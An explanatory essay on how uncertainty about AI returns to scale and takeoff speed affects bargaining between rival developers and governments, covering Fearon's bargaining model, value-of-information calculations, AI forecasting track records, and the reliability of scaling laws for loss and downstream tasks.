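# Uncertainties about AI trajectories that only building and deploying systems can resolve

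## What rivals do not know about AI, and why it matters for bargaining

Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) are making plans without knowing how much more capable AI models will become as developers spend more on them, or how fast AI would improve once AI systems do most AI research. Forecasts and small trials may reduce both uncertainties, but someone may have to build a system, or put it into wide use, to resolve them. Anyone who hears "we have to build it to find out" has to judge whether that is true in the particular case, and whether the answer would justify building it.

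The question about spending is about scaling, which means training or running a model with more computing power, data or parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Returns to scale are the improvements in the model's abilities that result. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to past results. These relate a model's error to the computing power, data or parameters used in its training. A formula that fits past runs may not hold for a run a hundred times larger.

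If returns to scale extend a long way, the largest system will probably be the best one, so a laboratory should order chips and secure electricity years ahead. A government worried about a foreign rival should count that rival's data centres and perhaps restrict its supply of chips. If returns fade soon, the same data centres look like an expensive mistake, at least as a way to get more capable models. The laboratory does better to fund research into new methods, and chip restrictions hold the rival back much less. A treaty that caps the size of training runs needs inspectors if returns extend far, because each signatory gives up something valuable and has a reason to cheat. If returns fade soon, signatories give up little by accepting the cap, and it achieves little.

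The question about AI-run research concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Researchers dispute how long takeoff would last. If it takes many years, a six-month lead gives a laboratory little more than a commercial advantage, because rivals have time to copy its work. Regulators can also see problems appear before they write rules about them. If takeoff lasts only a few months, the same lead could cover the entire period, and the leader might end up with systems that no rival can match. A government that expected a fast takeoff would want its safeguards and international agreements in place before it began. A laboratory would also have to finish safety work beforehand that it could do during a slower takeoff.

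Rivals' ignorance about AI takes two forms, which have different effects on whether they can reach an agreement. Shared uncertainty means that all sides are equally ignorant of a fact, such as what a training run of unprecedented size would produce when nobody has tried one. Private information is something one side knows and the other does not, such as the test results of an unreleased model. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which concerns artificial general intelligences (systems with broad abilities at or above the human level), Clifton applies the term to a party's willingness or ability to fight when others are uncertain about it. Real cases mix the two forms. The developer furthest ahead has seen results that its rivals have not, but still does not know what its next model will be able to do.

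### The bargaining range

The standard account of why rivals fail to agree comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rivals fight at all. War is destructive, so two sides that could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. An explanation of a war must therefore show what kept the two sides from a settlement they would both have preferred, not just that each expected to profit from the war.

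In a simple example of his model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide as they like. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side bears a cost of 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.3, which leaves up to 0.7 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are the costs, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

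For this result, Fearon assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently; that neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and that the prize is divisible. He thinks the last assumption is usually true in principle, because states can add side payments, link one dispute to another, or draw lots. Costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so a side with little to gain from victory counts as having high costs even if it expects little damage.

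For AI, the prize might be the commercial or military advantage that the most capable systems bring, and the fight might be a race to build them, which wastes money and hurries safety work. The arithmetic applies to any contest that uses up something both sides would rather keep, but it doesn't settle whether a race is enough like a war for the rest of the comparison to carry over.

Suppose instead that A expects to win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A values fighting at 0.7 and will accept no less. B values fighting at 0.4 and will offer A at most 0.6. No deal satisfies both, even though fighting is as wasteful as before. The bargaining range disappears whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.3) exceeds the total value the two sides would lose by fighting (here 0.2), so a modest disagreement can set off a contest only when that loss is small.

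Fearon considers three sources for such a gap. Leaders may be carried away by emotion. Analysts on the two sides may disagree about what a new technology or tactic will do because the world is complicated. Or one side may have private information that the other lacks. Fearon accepts only private information as a fully rational explanation, since by a standard definition two rational parties with the same information should hold the same beliefs. Even that explanation is incomplete, because the sides could tell each other what they know.

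Rivals have trouble sharing what they know because each would like the other to believe whatever improves its own terms. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew much more about how good its own reformed army was. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of that army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. Clifton describes the same difficulty more generally. A country might gladly reveal its strength if it could do so without also revealing the secret technology behind it. A laboratory that let a competitor examine its best unreleased model would face this problem immediately. When talk fails, rivals may learn each other's strength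 from the contest itself, and models of bargaining during war start from this idea.

### When nobody knows the answer

Shared uncertainty does not by itself make it harder for two governments to reach terms, even if neither knows anything about how AI will scale. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.9 if returns to scale extend far and 0.3 if they do not. Both sides know this and think the two cases equally likely, so A's chance is 0.6 on average. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the bargaining range still runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A fight with known odds was already a gamble, and shared uncertainty about scaling only replaces those odds with an average of the possible ones.

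Bargaining can also fail if A and B assign different probabilities to the same unknown. Suppose A puts the probability of far-reaching returns at five in six and B puts it at one in three. A then estimates its own chance at 0.8, while B estimates A's chance at 0.5. These estimates left no possible deal in the earlier example, and they do so here even though neither side is withholding information.

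Political scientists disagree about whether rational sides can go to war through mutual optimism, where each expects to do better by fighting than by settling. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that they cannot, provided that war requires both sides' consent and either side can always choose to settle. In their example, two players each roll a die, look only at their own number, and may agree to bet on who rolled higher, at a small cost to each. A player with a 4 may like her odds at first, but her opponent would refuse to bet with a 3 or less. Against an opponent with at least a 4 she can only tie or lose, so she refuses too. By the same reasoning, players won't bet with a 5, and then won't bet with a 6 either, because two sixes tie and both players still pay the cost. Slantchev and Tarar object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that these rules let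 one side impose peace on an opponent who would strictly prefer to fight. In the model they defend, one side makes a final offer to an opponent of unknown strength. If it thinks the opponent is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong opponent refuses and fights. Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that only one side has private information in that model, so the optimism cannot be mutual. Fey and Ramsay (2019) add an example in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* in which both sides are pessimistic about a war and fight anyway. Debs (2020) defends mutual optimism in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* by arguing that a rival may attack because it cares a great deal about the stakes, so its eagerness to fight is weak evidence that it is strong.

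Fey and Ramsay grant an exception that may be the important part of this dispute for AI. If the sides start from different prior beliefs, which no private information explains, war through mutual optimism becomes possible again. This seems to describe many disagreements about scaling and takeoff. Two people can read the same published results and expect quite different things because they began with different views of how technologies develop. Fearon would call this bounded rationality, and perhaps it is, but the disagreement would remain. Disclosure would not help, since neither side has anything to disclose. New evidence that both accept might help, which is a reason to run an experiment. The evidence would not have to settle the question, since in the example a deal becomes possible again once the two probabilities come within a third of each other.

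### When the answer arrives after the deal

Now suppose the sides agree about everything, including the odds on what neither of them knows. They sign a settlement that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. A year later somebody trains the enormous model, and everyone learns how far returns to scale extend.

| What both sides believe about A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting |
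|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

If A's chance turns out to be 0.9, A can get 0.8 by fighting and will not keep to 0.6. If it turns out to be 0.3, B can get 0.6 by fighting and will not keep to 0.4. These are the only two possibilities, so one side will break the agreement once A's chance is known. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would accept fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Clifton gives a simpler version, in which two countries draw lots for a holy site that they cannot divide. Both prefer the draw to a war, but afterwards the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result.

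Reopening the terms need not lead to a fight. The table shows a bargaining range in every row, so once both sides have seen the answer, they can settle again within the new range. But they lose the insurance in the original bargain. If they settle in the middle of whichever range applies, B gets 0.1 or 0.7 instead of a certain 0.4, and a cautious government would much prefer the 0.4. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a related argument against the common advice to put off lasting agreements until people know more. Some deals benefit both parties only while they share their uncertainty about the future, so the parties have to make them early. That seems right, but an early agreement is worth little without some way to hold the lucky side to it later.

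A fight is more likely if both sides can foresee which of them events will favour. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining side attacks a rising one. In a modified version of the example, the prize pays out 1 in every period, a payoff one period later counts for 0.9 as much, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 now to 0.9 in the next period and stay there. From then on, A can demand 0.91 of the prize each period, because B would rather concede that much than fight. Even if A gives B the entire prize in the first period, B's payoffs from keeping the peace add up to only 1.81. Fighting at once, for a single cost of 0.1, is worth 3.9 to B. So B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it agrees with A about the odds now and later and does not fear that A will ever attack.

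A fast takeoff with a known leader would have this structure. The leader could promise to share the gains afterwards, but once no rival can match it, nobody can hold it to the promise. In a slow takeoff the same promise matters less. If A rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over six periods, in steps of 0.05, then by Fearon's condition B never has a reason to attack. A can keep the peace by leaving B about 0.84 of the prize in the first period and somewhat less in each later period. A period is roughly the time the two sides need to revise their terms, so a one-year takeoff is fast for governments that take two years to renegotiate an agreement.

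## How to tell whether a question needs an experiment

Two governments that disagree about AI do not have to wait for somebody to train the enormous model if they can learn what it can do from cheaper evidence. Four checks help determine whether such evidence exists. Even if it doesn't, an experiment may not be justified, because the answer has to be worth what the experiment costs.

### Four checks

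A forecaster can first check whether a smaller system already shows the quantity in question. For example, she might want to know how long a software task next year's models will be able to complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, covers models from 2019 onwards, so she can extend the series much as she would a scaling law. She would have no such series for predicting when models will design useful tests of other AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. METR's staff did not find a single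 AI-designed test useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A score of zero is equally consistent with success next year and success in 2040. Rating how far each design fell short might reveal a trend, so sometimes the question only needs a finer measure.

Even a well-measured pattern may not extend far enough to support a forecast. As a rule of thumb, it should already have held over a range as wide as the extrapolation. Suppose someone wants to know when a model will complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 working hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, so the forecast needs another factor of 14. The measured range is much wider than that, since *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 30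 seconds. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the pattern has held over a factor of 24, which is still enough. However, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes. If the true figure is 5.3 hours, the pattern has held over a factor of only 11 and the forecast needs a factor of 32.

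Some answers depend on how people react. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown and that the group urged developers to slow down. If developers take the advice, the date will be wrong even if every technical estimate behind it was right. A larger training run would not show whether they will take it. Forecasters can give a date for each policy, but they must still judge which policy people will choose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump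 did not.

The last check is whether building the system changes the answer. This matters for forecasting how fast AI models will improve next year, because a developer can use each new model to help build the next. METR spent 11 weeks studying this inside Anthropic. As The Indian Express reports, it found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed this acceleration. Forecasters can account for the feedback if they know how strong it is, but METR's estimate came from systems that Anthropic had already built.

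A question that fails one of these checks doesn't necessarily need the largest possible experiment. A run three times bigger than the last one adds to a short record, and a limited release shows how some users react. Feedback is harder to test with limited resources because each measurement requires another generation of models, but a developer can still pause to measure between generations.

### What an answer is worth

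Suppose a laboratory could build a very large system. The laboratory would gain 100 if returns to scale continue and lose 50 if they do not, and it puts the probability that they continue at 0.4. It could first run a small trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not returns continue.

| What the laboratory knows before deciding | When it builds | Expected value before paying for the information |
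|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | Always | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 |
| The result of the small trial | After an encouraging result | 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 50 = 26 |
| The true answer | If returns continue | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |

In the middle row, 0.32 is the chance that returns continue and the trial correctly indicates this (0.4 × 0.8), and 0.12 is the chance that they stop but the trial wrongly indicates that they continue (0.6 × 0.2). The trial raises the expected value from 10 to 26, so it is worth paying up to 16 for. Perfect knowledge would be worth up to 30. Building the system would also reveal whether returns continue, but a laboratory that builds to find out is in the top row and loses 50 if they stop.

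A less accurate trial is worth nothing if it is right less than about 57% of the time, because the laboratory should then build even after a discouraging result. The value of a trial also depends on the possible loss. If failure meant a loss of 70 instead of 50, the laboratory would not build on the odds alone, and the original trial would be worth up to 23.6.

The 80% is the hardest number to find. A forecast can replace the trial and costs almost nothing, so it would be the better choice if it were equally reliable. The record of past AI forecasts gives some idea of whether it would be.

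### How forecasts of AI have done

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts METR's finding, reported in 2025, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about an hour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after that model. Doubling every seven months would have given Opus 4.5 a horizon of just under two and a half hours, and doubling every four months would have given it about four and three-quarters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates five hours and twenty minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to about twelve. The seven-month forecast was too low, falling below that interval. The four-month forecast was close to the estimate, although it rested on much less data.

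By then METR had also expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. Over the full series it stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. A forecast of the post-2023 trend could therefore be off by a fifth even if no model had improved faster than expected.

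During 2026 the models also approached the ceiling of the test. METR thought 31 of its tasks would take people at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 14 January Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Lee thinks the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, finds that uncertainty about the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor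 of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate therefore seems more trustworthy than any particular horizon, unless METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Whether these horizons predict performance on ordinary work is a separate question. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are almost no guide to it, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is still below half, on tasks much shorter than the 12-hour horizon METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the famous extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do.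 The two estimates cover different models and different tasks, and OpenAI's agents did improve, doubling their success rate in seven months. Even so, a manager who expected agents to handle a day and a half of real work by now would have been disappointed.

At least one expert panel may have been too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from AI specialists. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A year later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof stands, its early date is surprising given the forecast but doesn't refute it, since a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years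 is about 6% a year. Murphy and colleagues also note that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI laboratories have warned about imminent superintelligence, and one proof does little to show which group is right.

The AI Futures Project has judged its own scenario too fast in one assessment and possibly too slow in another. The scenario, *AI 2027*, was published in April 2025 and describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had been below the 85% predicted for mid-2025. It puts overall progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, though the median across individual predictions is 84%. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the group said that AI's acceleration of research might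 be five months ahead of the scenario. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The two assessments can both be right, because the earlier one averaged many kinds of prediction and the later one concerned only how much AI was accelerating AI research.

### Which errors were avoidable

Some of these forecasts contained mistakes that better data or more careful wording would have fixed, without a new AI system. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026), *AI 2027* started from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its study of this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, revised *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it framed a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

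Forecasters outside Anthropic needed access to its existing results more than they needed another experiment. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found a speedup of roughly 2 times but would not be surprised by a true value as low as 1.3, so these forecasts may be less wrong than they look. Still, most people guessed low, and they did so without the relevant evidence. The acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic had those results while outsiders were still arguing.

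How well models would score on ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to being a question that no method could have answered in advance. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it, and the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.50% for the best model at the test's launch in March 2026. Its July post *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for the model of that name. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize obtained that score with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember, so it is the score to compare with those of other companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, so a forecast that didn't specify the harness could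 look right or badly wrong depending on which score was used to check it.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that AI would need many more actions than people even in games it could solve. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Testing the March models more carefully would probably not have revealed this, because they solved so little that there were few successful games to compare. ARC Prize now thinks the pattern is close to all-or-nothing, since a frontier model that works out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Seeing this required building a model that could work out the rules, but OpenAI was building Astra anyway, and the standard test cost only about $26,000 to run.

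## How far results from small models predict large ones

Early results on ARC-AGI-3 gave little hint of how well Astra would do, but developers can often forecast a large model's loss before they build it. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

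### Fitting a scaling law

A common scaling law for loss is

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

*C* is the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computing power because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* sets the size of the gap between the model's loss and *E*, and α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as *C* grows. If α is 0.1, ten times the computing power leaves 79% of the gap, and 10,000 times leaves 40%.

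To forecast the loss of a full-scale run, a developer trains a series of small models and finds the values of *E*, *A* and α that best fit their losses. It then puts the large run's computing power into the formula, and later compares the forecast with the actual loss.

The developer must also divide its computing power between a larger model and more training data. A fuller version of the law has a term for each:

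loss = *E* + *a*/*N*<sup>*p*</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>*q*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *p* and *q* are exponents. Computing power is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, and with the best split between *N* and *D*, the fuller law reduces to the simple one, with α = *pq*/(*p* + *q*). If *p* and *q* are both 0.3, α is 0.15. The best split was hard to find. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that an influential 2020 study recommended making models grow much faster than their training data, which left early language models with too little data. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate.

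OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results, it forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate but doesn't give the error as a number.

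OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It used a similar law, in which the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of *C*. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. These forecasts were a success, but they did not cover GPT-4's overall score of 67%, which includes the hardest problems.

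Extrapolating this far is risky because small runs give little information about *E*. Suppose a laboratory's small runs range from *C* = 1 to *C* = 100. Within that range, the laws 2 + *C*<sup>−0.1</sup> and 1.5 + 1.5 × *C*<sup>−0.0613</sup> differ by less than 0.01, so random variation between runs could hide the difference. At *C* = 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times the largest small run, the first law gives a loss of 2.25 and the second 2.14. If the laboratory relied on the second law but the first was true, it would need about 280 times the computing power it had planned for to reach the loss it expected.

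Lourie, Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million, which takes about 60 times the computing power of the largest model in the fit. The forecasts worked, but only after extensive tuning, meaning a search over settings such as how much each training step changes the model. With four combinations of settings at each size they could see no law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models make this search practical, since a single run at a billion parameters takes as much computing power as 65,536 runs at 4 million. When they fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves were close together near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of *E* varied widely.

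The choice of *E* can even reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it within a workable range. If each design had its own *E*, the one that did worse in their tests appeared to overtake the other at sizes beyond those they tried, but if both had the same *E*, it never caught up. They preferred the design that did better at sizes near those they tested, which seems sensible, but a laboratory planning a far larger model still couldn't be sure which design would do better.

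### From loss to useful ability

Governments may want to know whether a model can write malware, and customers whether it can do their accounts, but performance on such downstream tasks is harder to forecast than loss. Loss is averaged over an enormous number of tokens, so small improvements are measurable even in tiny models. Downstream scores often count only complete successes, so a model that gets most of the way through a task scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress.

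Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model must get every step right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. If that chance is 0.99, the model completes the task 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). If it is 0.985, the model completes it 47% of the time. A forecaster who is wrong by half a percentage point per step would therefore be wrong by about 14 points on the whole task. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes, so the example exaggerates how fragile they are. Forecasters like logarithms because the log of the overall success rate here is just 50 times the log of the success rate per step, so a smooth trend in one is a smooth trend in the other. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used the log of the pass rate.

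In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 downstream tasks, and found that scores followed a simple law on 18 of them (39%). On those tasks, scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily for a close fit, or showed no trend.

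The share of tasks that could be forecast may be higher or lower than 39%. A better formula might capture some sudden jumps, and a close fit to existing models does not guarantee a good forecast for larger ones. The paper's comparison with a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, may be more worrying. Of the ten tasks that appeared in both, three showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose smoothly with scale in one study and went up and down in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another test, BoolQ, the trend disappeared in the second study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

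Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties if they only want to compare designs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, and they confirmed this on a few easy tasks. So a design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the corresponding abilities. But researchers still can't predict from this what those abilities will be, and the relationship no longer holds when the training data change, as they usually do between generations of models.

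Three papers try to forecast the scores themselves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. This measure improves before the score does, because a model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of several thousand finished models. For each amount of pretraining compute (the computing power used to train a model to predict text), it estimates a score that only 2% of models should exceed.

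| Study | What the forecaster has seen | What the method forecasts | Average error, in percentage points | Error of simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | The first 80,000 steps of a run | Scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far | 2.4 | 5.9 using loss, 5.5 using compute |
| Hu and colleagues | The first fifth of a run | Scores over the rest of the run | 2.0 | 3.6 using loss |
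| Zhang and colleagues | Models from one period | Near-best scores in the next period, at similar compute | 2.2 | 3.6 ignoring compute |

The errors are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues measure error as the gap between the share of models at or below the curve and the intended 98%. All three improve on simpler methods, but none shows that a forecaster can use small models alone to predict what a much larger one will do.

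Patel and colleagues made their long forecasts within a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, so they tested longer training, not a larger model. Their method beat both simpler methods on only five of the ten tasks. On a set of elementary science questions, the forecast from compute was almost exact, while theirs was off by 6.9 points. Hu and colleagues did test larger models. Their network, trained on models of up to 1 billion parameters, outperformed the simpler method on models of up to 12 billion, even though the simpler method was given the true later loss. The network also picked the better of two runs 77% of the time, against 64% for the simpler method. The 77% is close to the 80% for the imaginary small trial described earlier, but choosing between two runs is a different problem from deciding whether to build at all. The developer also has to begin the large run before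 the network can forecast its results.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a curve from one period would still hold in the next, without forecasting beyond the range of compute they had seen. On four of six tests it did, to within about 2 points. Mathematics was the clearest exception. They estimate that the near-best score of a 13-billion-parameter model on a hard maths test rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. A forecast based on size alone would have missed nearly all of this increase.

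### Are sudden jumps real?

Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities in 2022, which seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued the next year that the choice of metric can produce such jumps. For example, if successive models succeed at each step of a 50-step task with probability 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, they complete the whole task 0.5%, 8%, 36% and 61% of the time. Somebody who tested only whole tasks would think the ability had appeared suddenly, even though the models had been improving at each step all along.

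A better metric does not remove every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work by Zhao and colleagues on improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent". Even where a smooth metric exists, completing the whole task is often what matters, since a cyberattack that fails at the last step does much less harm. The jump from 0.5% to 61% in the rate of completing the whole task therefore matters to anyone defending a network, however the success rate per step changed.

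For forecasting, the main question in this dispute is whether researchers can find the smooth metric before the jump. Finding it afterwards only helps explain the jump. They also need to know how the metric translates into success on the whole task, which is easy in the example only because it assumes 50 equally hard steps. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for evaluations designed so that performance changes predictably with scale, which would help with tasks that people already know they care about.

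GPT-4's result on a task called Hindsight Neglect is hard to explain by the choice of metric alone. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. A finer metric might have revealed some early sign of the reversal, but the smaller models' scores suggested that a larger model would do worse.

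### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Pass rates cannot exceed 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve that levels off:

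pass rate = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, *R*<sub>max</sub> is its ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of computing needed to achieve half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of a run on maths problems, closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. In three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

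The curve helps in choosing a method, because some methods that lead early have a lower ceiling. In one comparison, storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But the main forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. They also measured the pass rate on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs that trained on fewer problems at a time, scores on outside tests stopped improving while this pass rate kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate could still mislead a customer.

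*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by the same amount every time computing power doubles. Both fit the data very well, and their forecasts are reliable up to about twice the computing power of the fitted runs in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The simpler law has no ceiling, so it must fail eventually. Gains usually start to level off only far beyond the computing power that most researchers can afford. Until then, both laws may fit a run that gives little evidence of where the gains will stop.

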